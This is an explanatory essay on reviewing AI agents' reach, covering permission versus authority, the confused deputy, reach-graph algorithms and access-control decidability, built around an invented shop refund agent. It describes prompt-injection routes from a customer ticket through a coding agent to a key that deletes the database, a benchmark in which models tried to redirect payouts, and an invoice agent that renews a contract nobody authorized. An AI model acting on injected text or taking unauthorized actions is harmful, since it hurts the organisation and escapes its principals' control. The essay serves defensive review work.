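# Mapping what a deployed AI system can affect, what cannot be undone, and what the safety argument trusts

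## What a safety review of an AI agent has to find out

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that its outputs cause actions. A chatbot can draft a refund letter, but a person decides whether to send it. An agent with email and payment tools can send the letter and pay the refund itself. An organisation carries out a safety review before it lets an agent work on live systems, and again when the agent gains new tools or data, to judge whether the setup is safe enough for its purpose.

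An agent's effects often extend beyond what its tools do directly. A file that the agent writes may start a program that has broader permissions than the agent, and a message may lead its reader to change a record that the agent cannot change itself. The reviewer therefore needs to map these effects, starting from the list of tools.

### The parts of an agent

The model takes in text and produces text, and by itself it changes nothing outside itself. Some of its output is a tool request, which names an operation and gives the values to run it with. Software called the harness acts on the request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security teams, describes the harness as the layer that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. The harness passes the instructions to the model, runs the requested tool, adds the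 result to the text the model reads next, and runs the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or something stops the loop. Some writers call the harness scaffolding. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus the scaffolding that gives it tools.

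A tool is an operation the agent can request, such as sending an email or running a command. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request through the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, transmit, transform, retrieve or act on information. This includes looking up a customer's address as well as paying her. The same review cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026 for a single standard, the Model Context Protocol, which gives models a common interface to tools. A growing share of these tools take actions.

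Many tools work only with a credential, such as a key, token or password, that lets its holder act on a system. The model does not need to see the credential, and OpenAI advises companies to keep long-lived ones out of the text the model reads. A reviewer has to find out everything the credential allows, which may be more than the tool needs. For example, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes a tool that is meant only to read from a database but connects through an account that can also update, insert and delete data.

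An agent's commands run in an execution environment, which can be a laptop, a server or a container (a partly walled-off compartment of a server). The agent can reach the environment's files, network connections and stored keys unless some control prevents it. The harness may not provide that control, as OpenAI's guide warns that a harness "does not inherently provide isolation or sandboxing".

Google's *Focus on Agents*, part of its Secure AI Framework, adds components that a list of tools would leave out. Memory carries facts from one session to the next, so an instruction an attacker plants today can take effect in an unrelated task next week. Auxiliary models, such as safety classifiers, have weaknesses of their own. Displaying an answer can also have an outside effect. If the answer contains an image whose web address includes private data, the reader's browser sends that data out when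 it fetches the image.

A review also has to identify the people involved. A principal is a person, organisation or program in whose name an action is taken. Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties involved in an agent's work in five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the systems that the tools act on. Those systems also supply text to the agent. For example, any stranger can write to an inbox that the agent reads for its user. NIST's document adds people who don't use the agent themselves but have dealings with it, including everyone who receives its emails.

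Different organisations may run these parts. A company can run the harness on its own servers while a provider runs the model, or it can leave both to the provider. In either case, according to OpenAI, the company remains responsible for deciding which data and applications the agent may use. If nobody at the company can inspect a part, the reviewer may have to ask the supplier for evidence about it.

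### The refund agent

One invented example, a shop's refund agent, serves throughout to test the definitions. No real shop or incident lies behind it. The agent handles customers' complaints, and it can:

- read support tickets, which customers write;
- refund up to €200 in a single call;
- send email to any address;
- write to a shared notes store;
- send work to a coding agent;
- ask a supervisor to approve a larger refund.

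The shop uses a coding agent because some complaints turn out to be about faults in its website. The agent proposes changes to the code repository, where the shop keeps its code. Every proposal triggers a build pipeline, a program that automatically assembles and tests code. The pipeline holds a deployment key, the credential for installing new versions of the software. That key can also be used to delete both the production database, which contains the shop's live order and customer records, and its backups.

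Nobody at the shop decided that the refund agent should have any access to the database, and each arrangement has an ordinary reason. But a sentence in a customer's ticket could in principle pass through the refund agent to the coding agent and lead it to propose a change, which the pipeline would then run on a machine that holds the key. To find out whether this chain works in practice, the review has to establish details such as whether code under test can read the key.

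### Three questions, and the safety case

For this agent or any other, the review has to answer three questions:

1. What can the system affect?
2. Which of those effects cannot be undone?
3. What must be true of which components for the safety argument to hold?

"System" here means the whole arrangement, including the pipeline and supervisor, because examining the model alone would not reveal the key. The review lists the other systems, data, people and agents that the system can affect, with the route to each. Likelihood doesn't determine what goes on the list, so the database belongs there even if the refund agent never sends a harmful request to the coding agent.

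It makes sense to leave likelihood out at this stage because agents go wrong for unrelated reasons. NIST separates attacks through the data a model meets in training or use, backdoors someone has deliberately placed in the model, and uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective. Each needs its own probability estimate, and some of those estimates would be little better than guesses. But the routes to the database are the same in every case. OWASP similarly defines excessive agency as the weakness that permits damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction".

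A safety review should ask separately whether each effect can be undone, because the answer determines which safeguards are useful. If the shop finds fifty mistaken refunds in the next morning's log, it can ask for the money back, or absorb the loss and correct the agent. If the log instead records the deletion of the database and its backups, the shop can use it to find out when the records were lost, but not to restore them. OWASP lists logging and rate limits among the measures that reduce the damage from excessive agency but don't prevent it. Such measures help considerably with mistaken refunds but very little with the deletion, which may take a single command.

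To answer the question about components, a reviewer needs a written safety argument, called a safety case. In a post that sketches safety cases for more capable future models, Anthropic follows the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) in defining one as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". A safety case makes claims, gives arguments that connect each claim to evidence, and rests on assumptions that it does not prove.

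Take a modest claim about the shop: the refund agent cannot pay out more than €200 in one call unless a supervisor agrees. The argument is that the payment system refuses any larger request that lacks a valid approval. For evidence, a tester sends a request for €201 and the payment system rejects it. The assumptions are that only the supervisor can produce a valid approval and that nobody alters the payment system after the test. (With a coding agent proposing changes to the shop's code, the assumption about alterations is less innocent than it looks.)

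This argument doesn't rely on the model, so the claim would hold even if a ticket completely deceived it. If the shop moved the €200 limit from the payment system to the model's written instructions, the wording of the claim would stay the same, but it would hold only if the model kept to the limit whatever a ticket contained. One rejected request for €201 is very weak evidence of that. The list of trusted components, meaning those whose failure could make a safety claim false, therefore depends on where the shop enforces its limits as well as on what it claims.

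Anthropic's post says a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It calls for an argument that others can check, ideally one that ends in a bound on the probability of catastrophe, and says a full case for an advanced model would likely run to hundreds of pages. A shop needs a far shorter case, but that case must also be made for the agent "in a given environment". The same refund agent would need a different and much shorter case if it ran next to a pipeline whose key could not delete anything.

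### Who asks for such a map

Several bodies have published non-binding guidance on agents, but they differ considerably in what they recommend companies write down.

NIST has so far mostly asked questions. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) issued a request for information about agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves. It asked how far developers can undo or roll back an agent's unwanted actions, and how they manage its interactions with outside people, digital services, machinery, access mechanisms such as logins, and other agents. Those categories would make sensible headings for a map of what an agent can affect, although NIST offered them only as examples within a question. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement among respondents that security worries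 hold back the adoption of agents and that established security practice needs adapting to them. Respondents also saw a role for government in offering implementation guidance.

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* asks an agent's owner seven questions about safeguards, including whether the agent has its own identity with narrow credentials, whether it keeps a record of its actions, and whether anyone has tested it against hostile instructions. Google would give the user the final say before irreversible, high-consequence actions. But the questionnaire does not ask the owner to list those actions, so an owner could answer yes to every question without having found the deployment key.

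OWASP's 2025 text attributes excessive agency to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy. It recommends fewer tools, fewer functions in each tool, narrower permissions and human approval for high-impact actions. The risk rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition, and OWASP (2026) says the new ranking draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports the same causes and much the same remedies for the new edition. A team has to know which functions exist before it can remove any, but its list would naturally stop at the agent's own tools. The refund agent arguably needs all six of its tools, and the key that can delete the database belongs to the pipeline, so such a list would leave the key out.

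OWASP also keeps a separate list of ten risks for agents, introduced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). They include leaked credentials that let an agent operate far beyond its intended scope, false signals that cascade through automated pipelines, and polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions. A reviewer can use these mainly as hints about where to look for routes. A further OWASP report calls for inventories of models, datasets, connectors, tools and external registries, according to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*. Such an inventory helps a company find every agent that contains a faulty component, but it doesn't show what any of those agents could do to a database.

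OpenAI's guide, from August 2026, comes closest to asking for a map. It tells security chiefs to keep an inventory of all agents, in trial or in production, with each agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. A second inventory lists approved capabilities, with the expected effect of each and the deployments that may use it. The guide then tells companies to set priorities by what an agent can affect, what it can complete without another decision, and how hard the effects are to reverse, and it supplies measures of reach to help them do so. It also asks for tests of capabilities in combination, because an agent that can both access sensitive data and send messages outside the company could disclose that data. The refund agent can do both, since it reads tickets and can email anyone.

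Even so, an inventory of this kind can be accurate and miss the worst effect. The guide describes a coding agent that reads an instruction, planted in a repository, to install an unapproved dependency and switch off a security test. The agent can propose changes but not merge them into the main code, and repository rules block unsafe changes, so the guide concludes that the harm stops short of production. At the shop, however, the pipeline runs on every proposal, merged or not, and holds the deployment key while it runs. The shop's inventory could accurately list the agent as "can propose changes, cannot merge them", but that entry would give a reader no reason to think an unmerged proposal could affect the database.

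## Permission, authority and authorization

An inventory of the refund agent's tools misses the database because it lists only what the agent can request directly, and the agent could reach the database through other systems. A permission is an operation that a system will carry out when the agent requests it directly, such as a €150 refund. Authority is broader and covers every effect the agent can bring about, directly or through other programs, agents and people. Authorization is what the agent's principal has decided it may do in this task. The refund agent has no permission to delete customer records, but it may still have the authority to delete them through the coding agent and the build pipeline, even though nobody has authorized it to do so.

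Permission, authority and authorization all differ from skill, which is how well the model can do a task. A model may lack the skill to use a permission it has, or be very good at something nobody authorized it to do.

Writers on agents use these words in different ways. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent mechanisms, treats a task's authorization as part of the user's authority, delegated under stated conditions. OpenAI's term "task-scoped authority" is close to authorization as defined above. Authority, as used here, does not imply anyone's approval.

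### Authority through intermediaries

The distinction between permission and authority comes from research on operating systems and programming languages. Miller's doctoral dissertation, *Robust Composition* (2006), explains it with two programs, Alice and Bob, and the password file of a Unix computer. Alice has permission to write to the file. Bob does not, but he has permission to send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever text Bob sends, then Bob can change the file and has authority over it. An administrator can look up both permissions, but Bob's authority also depends on Alice's behaviour, which a list of permissions does not record.

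Miller points out that reviewers who look only at permissions can reach the wrong conclusion even when everyone follows good security practice. Suppose the shop keeps the bank's credential away from the refund agent, inside a small payment service that enforces the €200 limit. This design is sensible, but a list of programs with permission to use the bank account will now include the payment service and not the agent.

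Some researchers had looked only at permissions and concluded that systems built on capabilities, a kind of access right, could never withdraw access once they had given it. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro, had already challenged such misconceptions. Miller's dissertation gives the counterexample of a forwarding program, first described in 1974, that passes on Bob's messages until its owner switches it off. Bob then still has permission to call the forwarder, but he no longer has the authority that came with it. Miller defined permission and authority informally. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions for a small programming language.

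Authority is much harder to compute than permission. Whether Bob will ever be able to change the file depends on what every program in between will do, which nobody can predict in general. Miller therefore works with bounds, which are sets that certainly contain the true authority and may contain more. A topology-based bound uses only who is connected to whom, and assumes that every intermediary will do anything its permissions allow. A behaviour-based bound also uses knowledge of what some of the intermediaries will do. If EA is the authority the agent will eventually have, BA the behaviour-based bound and TA the topology-based bound, then

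EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA.

A reviewer can safely rule out any effect that is missing from either bound, because it is also missing from EA. The topology-based bound is easy to compute, but it is so large that a reviewer who relied on it would reject many harmless arrangements. Miller prefers the behaviour-based bound, because a reviewer who relies on it will never approve a dangerous arrangement and will often approve a safe one. A reviewer can't safely rule out an effect that is missing from a list of current permissions, because the list is a subset of EA and can leave out real effects.

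At the shop, the topology-based bound includes deletion of the database, since a chain of connections runs from the ticket to the deployment key. If an engineer reads the pipeline's code and finds that it removes the key before running any unmerged proposal, the behaviour-based bound no longer includes that route. The engineer can't do the same for the coding agent, because nobody can establish by inspection what its model will do with every possible message. Miller advises reasoning from behaviour only about components one relies on and has grounds to understand, and from connections alone about the rest. The drawback of reasoning from the pipeline's behaviour is that the safety case now relies on its code.

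Two agents can have identical permissions and different authority. Suppose the shop runs a copy of the refund agent in each of two countries, with the same tools and limits. In the first country, staff read the agent's notes and nothing happens automatically. In the second, a nightly script reads the agent's notes and issues a €50 voucher to every customer listed under "goodwill". Only the second agent can cause vouchers to be issued, although neither has a voucher tool. If someone later installs the script in the first country, that agent's authority will grow without any change to the agent.

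### The confused deputy

An intermediary is especially dangerous when it has rights of its own and takes instructions from someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the standard case, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how people used the programming language to a file in SYSX, so the engineers gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing file was in SYSX too. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the output replaced the billing records.

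The user chose the file, and the compiler used its own right to write to it. The operating system checked only that right, and the compiler had no way to indicate that it was making this particular request on the user's behalf. In Miller's terms, the user had authority over the billing file without having permission to write to it. Hardy observes that the code for the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the engineers granted the licence.

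Checking file names in the compiler would not have been enough, because users sometimes had good reasons to send output to another directory, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one in SYSX. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose which of its two sets of rights a request should use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and cannot give it a right he doesn't have. Similarly, the shop's payment system could supply a reference to the card that paid for each order. The refund agent could then request a refund to that card, but a sentence in a ticket could not redirect the money to a stranger's account.

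The ticket corresponds to the file name in Hardy's story. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Surapani and colleagues classify this as a variant of the confused deputy. The text comes from an outside source with no rights over the user's affairs, but the agent acts on it with the user's authority.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether common software for building agents guards against this. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of two general frameworks, LangChain with LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company. He looked for a check that runs before the model's tool request is executed, compares the request's actual values, such as the amount and the destination account, with a policy, and refuses the request if they violate it. All three let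 a developer choose which tools an agent gets, which he calls capability gating. "Capability" here means a tool, not one of Hardy's references. None of the three checks the values against a policy by default. They may check that an account number has the right format, but this doesn't stop an attacker from supplying their own valid account number.

To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a fixed request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain executed it against a simulated merchant system. His companion benchmark measures how often models produce such requests when the forbidden action is presented as a necessary step in the user's task. Twelve inexpensive models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models in 18.9%. Individual results ranged from 0% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini, a model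 from 2024. These were attempts in a sandbox, not breaches, and he gives no confidence intervals for the two averages.

His remedy, ScopeGate, is a program that checks each request before it runs. It allows only listed tools, approved values and amounts below a ceiling, requires a key that guards against repeated execution, and refuses everything else. The lists must come from the company and never from a model's output, since an injection that corrupts the request could also corrupt the list. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get past it. Over 40 rounds, an attacking model that learned the reason for each refusal made 29 unauthorized requests, and ScopeGate blocked them all. In a separate test, it let through all ten legitimate requests.

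These zeros are modest evidence. Even if the 29 requests had been independent, no successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 10%, and the same person wrote the control and the tests. The source code audit is more solid because anyone can repeat it on the versions he names. But it covers only the frameworks' defaults, which leave the check to the company that builds the agent, and a careful company may have added one.

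### Permitted but not authorized

A check on values can stop a payment to the wrong account but miss an unauthorized payment to the right one. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing isn't interrupted. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, ScopeGate would presumably let the payment through. No attacker is involved and every component follows its rules, but the renewal commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent authority to make contracts.

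Authorization can also get lost when a company turns a decision into credentials. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person, and a system that implements this by issuing a credential for sending mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly and would deliver any text to anyone. They state the requirement as an inclusion, which in simplified form is

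E ⊆ P,

where E is the set of effects that the controls allow and P the set that the approved policy allows. Whatever lies in E but outside P is possible and unauthorized. The refund agent has an obvious case. The shop wants a supervisor to decide on refunds above €200, but the payment system checks each call separately, so the agent can pay out €400 in two calls. Zhou and Zhang find the same weakness in delegation: an agent with authorization to buy one item passes the job to two others, each of which has permission to buy one.

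Authorization can also change during a task while permissions stay the same. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a traveller who sets a $100 limit on a fare. If the fare rises from $80 to $120, the agent's booking tool still works, but the purchase needs a new decision from the traveller.

A complete list of current permissions may not determine what an agent may do after the next change. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before the organisation withdraws the rights it granted to the agent's manager. The export must not run if the agent's right to export came only through the manager, but it may run if the organisation had also granted that right to the agent directly. Before the withdrawal, the agent's permissions are identical in both cases. The paper proves that, for N parties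 below the owner, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) arrangements of grants can be identical in who can reach whom and still require different decisions later. With five parties, that is at least 1,024 arrangements.

They also gave four openly available models short extracts from such histories, arranged in pairs with opposite correct answers. The models got at most 2 of 16 pairs right, but 15 or 16 when a trusted system supplied the current decision. A company that lets agents delegate work should therefore keep a record of who granted what rather than expect the model to reconstruct it.

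Tests can miss part of an agent's authority if its model lacks the skill to use it. Suppose the coding agent has a credential for an unusual database, but its model doesn't know the command that deletes a table, so no test deletes one. The reviewer should still count deletion as part of the agent's authority, because an attacker could write the exact command in a ticket for the model to copy, and the shop may switch to a more skilled model.

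Skill alone gives an agent no authority over a system it has no route to, if the surrounding software enforces its rules. Miller assumes this enforcement and leaves hidden channels between programs out of the analysis. A reviewer would need evidence of enforcement for a model that is good at finding software flaws.

### Three measures of what an agent can affect

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible despite security controls. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can cause before a person or system independent of the agent has to make a further decision.

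The table applies them to the refund agent, first assuming that code under test can read the deployment key, and then assuming that the pipeline withholds the key from unmerged proposals. In both cases, a developer reviews each change before merging it.

| Measure | Key readable during tests | Key withheld from unmerged proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Tickets, payments, notes, every email address, the code repository, the pipeline, the database and its backups | The same, because merged code can still affect the database |
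| Effective blast radius | Loss of the database and backups, disclosure of customers' complaints, any number of refunds up to €200 | Disclosure and repeated refunds, plus loss of the database if a developer merges harmful code |
| Maximum completed effect | Loss of the database and its backups | Disclosure of complaints, or a long run of refunds |

The change to the pipeline greatly reduces the maximum completed effect but leaves the reachable surface unchanged, so a team that measured only the surface would see no benefit. The €200 limit achieves less than it seems to, because a thousand calls at the limit would pay out €200,000. Forbidding repeated refunds in the model's instructions would not reduce the blast radius, since OpenAI counts only enforced controls.

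The third measure depends on what counts as an independent decision. The coding agent's model can decline a request, but it would be unwise to count this as independent. The model works from text that came from the same ticket, so an attacker who deceives the first model has a fair chance of deceiving the second. The supervisor's approval is a separate decision, but it applies only to large refunds and is not required to reach the database. OpenAI also warns that requiring approval before an agent sends a message does not stop sensitive records the agent has already read from leaving by another permitted path.

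OpenAI's guide defines blast radius inconsistently, first as the harm still "possible" after controls and on the next page as the "plausible" scope and severity of harm. It is possible for a developer to merge code that deletes the database, but whether that is plausible depends on how carefully the shop's developers read code before merging it.

### Worst-case authority or likely behaviour

Security researchers have long disagreed about whether a review should rate an agent by the worst it has the authority to do or by what it is likely to do.

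The best argument for considering the worst case is that nobody has a trustworthy estimate of the likelihood, and an analysis of authority doesn't need one. An attacker picks the input, so an average over ordinary inputs means little. In Mellafe Zuvic's benchmark, the model GLM-4.7 attempted the forbidden action in 28.3% of trials when the injected instruction was crude, and in all trials when the instruction looked like part of the task. Ordinary operation is no better a guide, because a normal run can leave excessive access unused, as Zhou and Zhang note. Small probabilities also add up. If one ticket in 10,000 led to a harmful proposal and the shop received 1,000 tickets a day, it should expect a harmful proposal about every ten days.

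The case for rating agents by their likely behaviour is that nearly all of them would get the top rating if judged by the worst case, since any agent that can email an employee could talk her into anything she is able to do. Miller makes a related complaint about theorists who assumed that all programs are hostile. Their assumption was safe, but it left out programs written to enforce security, and it led them to declare workable policies impossible. OpenAI also warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed tools. Companies already accept large worst-case risks from their staff. A bookkeeper may be able to empty the account, for example, and her employer relies mostly on the expectation that she won't.

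I would not — and a reviewer need not — treat these as the only options.

Miller's behaviour-based bound takes account of behaviour without estimating how likely it is. It excludes an effect only when a reviewer has grounds to believe that some component will block it whatever the input. An engineer can get such grounds from reading the pipeline's code, but a tester cannot get them from watching a model refuse a hundred injected instructions, because the next attacker may phrase the instruction differently.

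It therefore seems reasonable for a review to list every effect possible under worst-case authority, and to remove an effect only when verified behaviour rules it out. Measured rates can then help the shop decide what to fix first. Zhou and Zhang similarly recommend that tests record both how an agent behaves and which unauthorized effects it could still cause. A measured error rate may be enough for mistaken €200 refunds, because the shop can compare the expected loss with the cost of more supervision. But a low rate in testing is a poor reason to leave the agent able to destroy the database and its backups when the shop could withhold the key.

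## Computing everything an agent can reach

A reviewer can compute most of the worst-case effects from a graph whose nodes are systems, data stores, credentials, agents and people. An edge from one node to another means that whoever controls or influences the first can read, change, trigger or persuade the second. The reviewer labels each edge with which of these is possible and under what conditions. An agent's reach is the set of nodes one can get to by following edges from the agent. Reach shows where the agent's effects can occur, and the edge labels show what kind.

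### The algorithm

Some conditions are facts about the setup, such as whether the pipeline builds proposals that nobody has merged. The reviewer checks these beforehand and omits an edge only if there is good evidence that its condition is false. Other conditions require the agent to already reach something, such as a key. An edge is therefore a pair (S, v), where S is the set of nodes the agent must already reach and v is the node the edge adds. For most edges, S has one member.

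The computation starts from R₀ = {agent}. Each round adds every node whose requirements are already in the set:

Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ {v : some edge (S, v) has S ⊆ Rᵢ}.

The program stops at the first round that adds no nodes. Every earlier round adds at least one, so a graph with n nodes besides the agent needs at most n + 1 rounds. The order in which the program examines the edges doesn't affect the result, because adding a node never makes a usable edge unusable. To avoid rereading the whole graph in each round, the program can keep a count, for each edge, of the required nodes that are still missing, and add the edge's target when the count reaches zero. The running time is then proportional to the size of the edge list, so even a large company could rerun the calculation after every change to its setup.

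In the refund agent's graph, the production database and its backups share a node because the same key deletes both. "Email recipients" stands for everyone with an email address. The calculation assumes that code under test can read the deployment key.

| Round | Nodes added | What adds them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ticket system, payment system, email recipients, notes store, coding agent, supervisor | The agent's six tools | 6 |
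| 2 | Code repository | The coding agent proposes a change | 7 |
| 3 | Build pipeline | Every proposal triggers a build | 8 |
| 4 | Deployment key | Code under test reads the key | 9 |
| 5 | Production database and backups | The key, used from the pipeline's machine | 10 |
| 6 | None | | 10 |

The edge in round 5 requires both the key and the pipeline. Suppose the database accepts commands only from the shop's build machines. An agent then needs both the key and access to a build machine to reach the database, so the reviewer should draw one edge that requires both nodes. Two separate edges, one from each node, would happen to give the right total here, but they would give the wrong one if the shop removed the key, because the pipeline alone would still appear to lead to the database. Drawing no edge because neither node is sufficient alone would leave the database off the map.

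If the shop takes the key out of the pipeline altogether, the calculation stops after round 3 with eight nodes. That total holds for the graph as drawn, which leaves out the remaining route through a developer who merges harmful code. (What it takes to persuade people is a separate matter.)

The number of nodes the agent can still reach is a poor guide to which repair is best. Stopping automatic builds of unmerged proposals would leave seven reachable nodes, compared with eight after removing the key, but developers would lose the tests they rely on before merging. Both repairs cut the same route to the database, and removing the key probably interferes less with ordinary work.

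### Limits on amounts

The reach calculation doesn't measure how much the agent can affect each system. The payment system joins the set in round 1 however much money the agent can take from it. If each call pays out at most L and the agent makes n calls, the loss is at most nL, so the cap on each call doesn't limit the total loss unless something also limits n. At one call per second, the thousand calls that pay out €200,000 would take less than 17 minutes.

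Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on authorization for agents and named two main gaps that remain. One is limits on such totals, which they call aggregation bounds, and the other is enforcement while the agent runs.

A ceiling of €2,000 a day on the whole account would cap the daily loss at that amount, but a ceiling on each session would not if anyone who writes a ticket can start a new session. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that tracks a session's history and budget and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. They note that its guarantee assumes that the restrictions are adequate and that decisions are made one at a time. If decisions overlap, two €200 requests can both pass with only €200 left in the budget, because each check can read the balance before either payment reduces it.

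### What no algorithm can decide

The reach calculation always finishes because the graph is fixed. But programs create files, start other programs and pass on rights while they run. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can determine, for every system that changes in this way, who might eventually obtain a right.

Their model is a table with a row for each subject (something active, such as a running program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Subjects also count as objects. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. The system has a finite list of commands, each of which tests whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they all are, carries out a fixed sequence of elementary operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, one command lets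 a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. The safety question is whether, from a given starting table, some sequence of commands can enter a particular right in a cell that lacked it.

A right counts even if the same command adds and then deletes it, because a real program could copy the file in between. For the same reason, a deployment key that is on the build machine for only two minutes belongs in the shop's graph.

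The proof shows that such a table can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Harrison and colleagues represent each tape cell by a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order, and has a right to itself that stands for the symbol in its cell. Another right marks the machine's position on the tape and its state. Each move of the machine becomes a command, and a move past the last cell creates a new subject. The right that stands for the final state then enters the table exactly when the machine enters that state. An algorithm for the safety question could therefore determine, for every Turing machine, whether it ever enters its final state, which no algorithm can do.

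Finding a separate algorithm for each system is not always possible either. Harrison and colleagues construct a fixed list of commands that imitates a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program, and no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting table under those commands.

This result doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe, or finding an algorithm for a restricted class of systems. Harrison and colleagues give two such classes, and the lecture slides *Decidability* (2014), from a computer security course, list further results.

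| Restriction on the commands | Can an algorithm decide safety? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| No command creates anything | Yes, but probably in exponential time |
| Each command performs one elementary operation | Yes |
| No command deletes or destroys anything | No |
| No command deletes or destroys anything, and each tests only one condition | Yes |

Creating objects makes the problem hard because it lets the table grow without limit. If each command performs only one operation, no command can both create an object and give someone a right to it. New objects therefore all start blank, and one of them can stand in for the rest. This limits the length of the shortest sequence of commands that leads to a leak, so a program can search every sequence up to that length. But Harrison and colleagues admit that this class of systems is not very realistic. Even a command that creates a file and makes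 its creator the owner performs two operations.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that the proof for this class wrongly assumes that deletions never matter. In their counterexample, the only subject has a right to itself, one command removes the right and another restores it. Restoring the right counts as a leak under the 1976 definition, but the right must be removed before it can be restored. They repaired the proof, and the result stands. They also argue that it is more natural to ask whether a right can appear where it was absent at the start. That question is undecidable too, even for one named subject, object and right. A reviewer who asks whether the refund agent can ever obtain the right to delete the database is asking a question of this form.

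If the coding agent can start helper agents, the reviewer draws one node in the reach graph for all the helpers the agent could ever start and gives that node every connection any of them might have. This keeps the graph finite, though it may overstate what a single helper can do.

The set of nodes only grows, which is harmless as long as each edge depends on things being present. But if a script issues vouchers only when a file called "hold" is absent, and the agent can delete that file, the algorithm won't discover that the deletion allows vouchers to be issued, so the reviewer has to draw an edge for it.

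Harrison and colleagues also recommend removing "reliable" subjects before running the test, meaning those who could hand over the right but are trusted not to. The shop's database administrator could give the key to anybody, so if we assume she can be persuaded, the graph will always show the database as within reach. Leaving her out makes the result more informative, but the safety case must then list her reliability as an assumption.

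### Rights and information

A narrower set of rules allows a fast and exact answer. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, observe that apparently simple protection primitives can "interact in extremely complex ways", which informal arguments tend to overlook. The take-grant model, which they helped to develop, has only four rules for changing rights. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, sets them out:

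- Take: a subject with the take right over a node can acquire any right which that node has.
- Grant: a subject with the grant right over a node can give it any right that the subject has.
- Create: a subject can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up rights that it has.

Under these rules, two subjects who cooperate can move rights in either direction along a take or grant edge. For example, suppose Ann has the grant right over Carl, which lets her give him rights but not take his directly. Ann creates a drop box over which she has take and grant rights, and gives Carl the grant right over it. Carl puts one of his own rights in the box, and Ann takes it out. A group of subjects connected by take or grant edges, called an island, can therefore share every right that any member has.

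*The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) restates a theorem by Lipton and Snyder that gives the exact conditions under which p can obtain a right to q. Some node s must already have that right. Either s must be a subject, which can act, or some subject must be able to take the right from s through a chain of take edges. Either p must be a subject, or some subject must be able to pass the right to p through a chain of take edges that ends in a grant edge. A series of islands must connect the subjects at the two ends, with a path between each island and the next whose edges follow one of four patterns. A program can test these conditions in time proportional to the size of the graph. Bishop points out that this holds even though subjects may create any number of new nodes.

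The model applies only to systems in which rights move by these rules. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* extended the model, used it to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system, and derived ways to fix them.

Even an exact answer about rights can miss a leak of information. In an example from Bishop and Snyder, Charlie can read a private file, and both he and Baker can read and write to a shared mailbox. Charlie copies the file into the mailbox, and Baker reads the copy. Baker never obtains a right to read the file. Bishop and Snyder call this de facto acquisition, as opposed to de jure acquisition, in which the reader has a right to the original. They give four rules for it:

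- Post: one subject reads what another has written to a shared place.
- Pass: a go-between reads from one place and writes to another.
- Spy: a subject reads from someone who has read the original.
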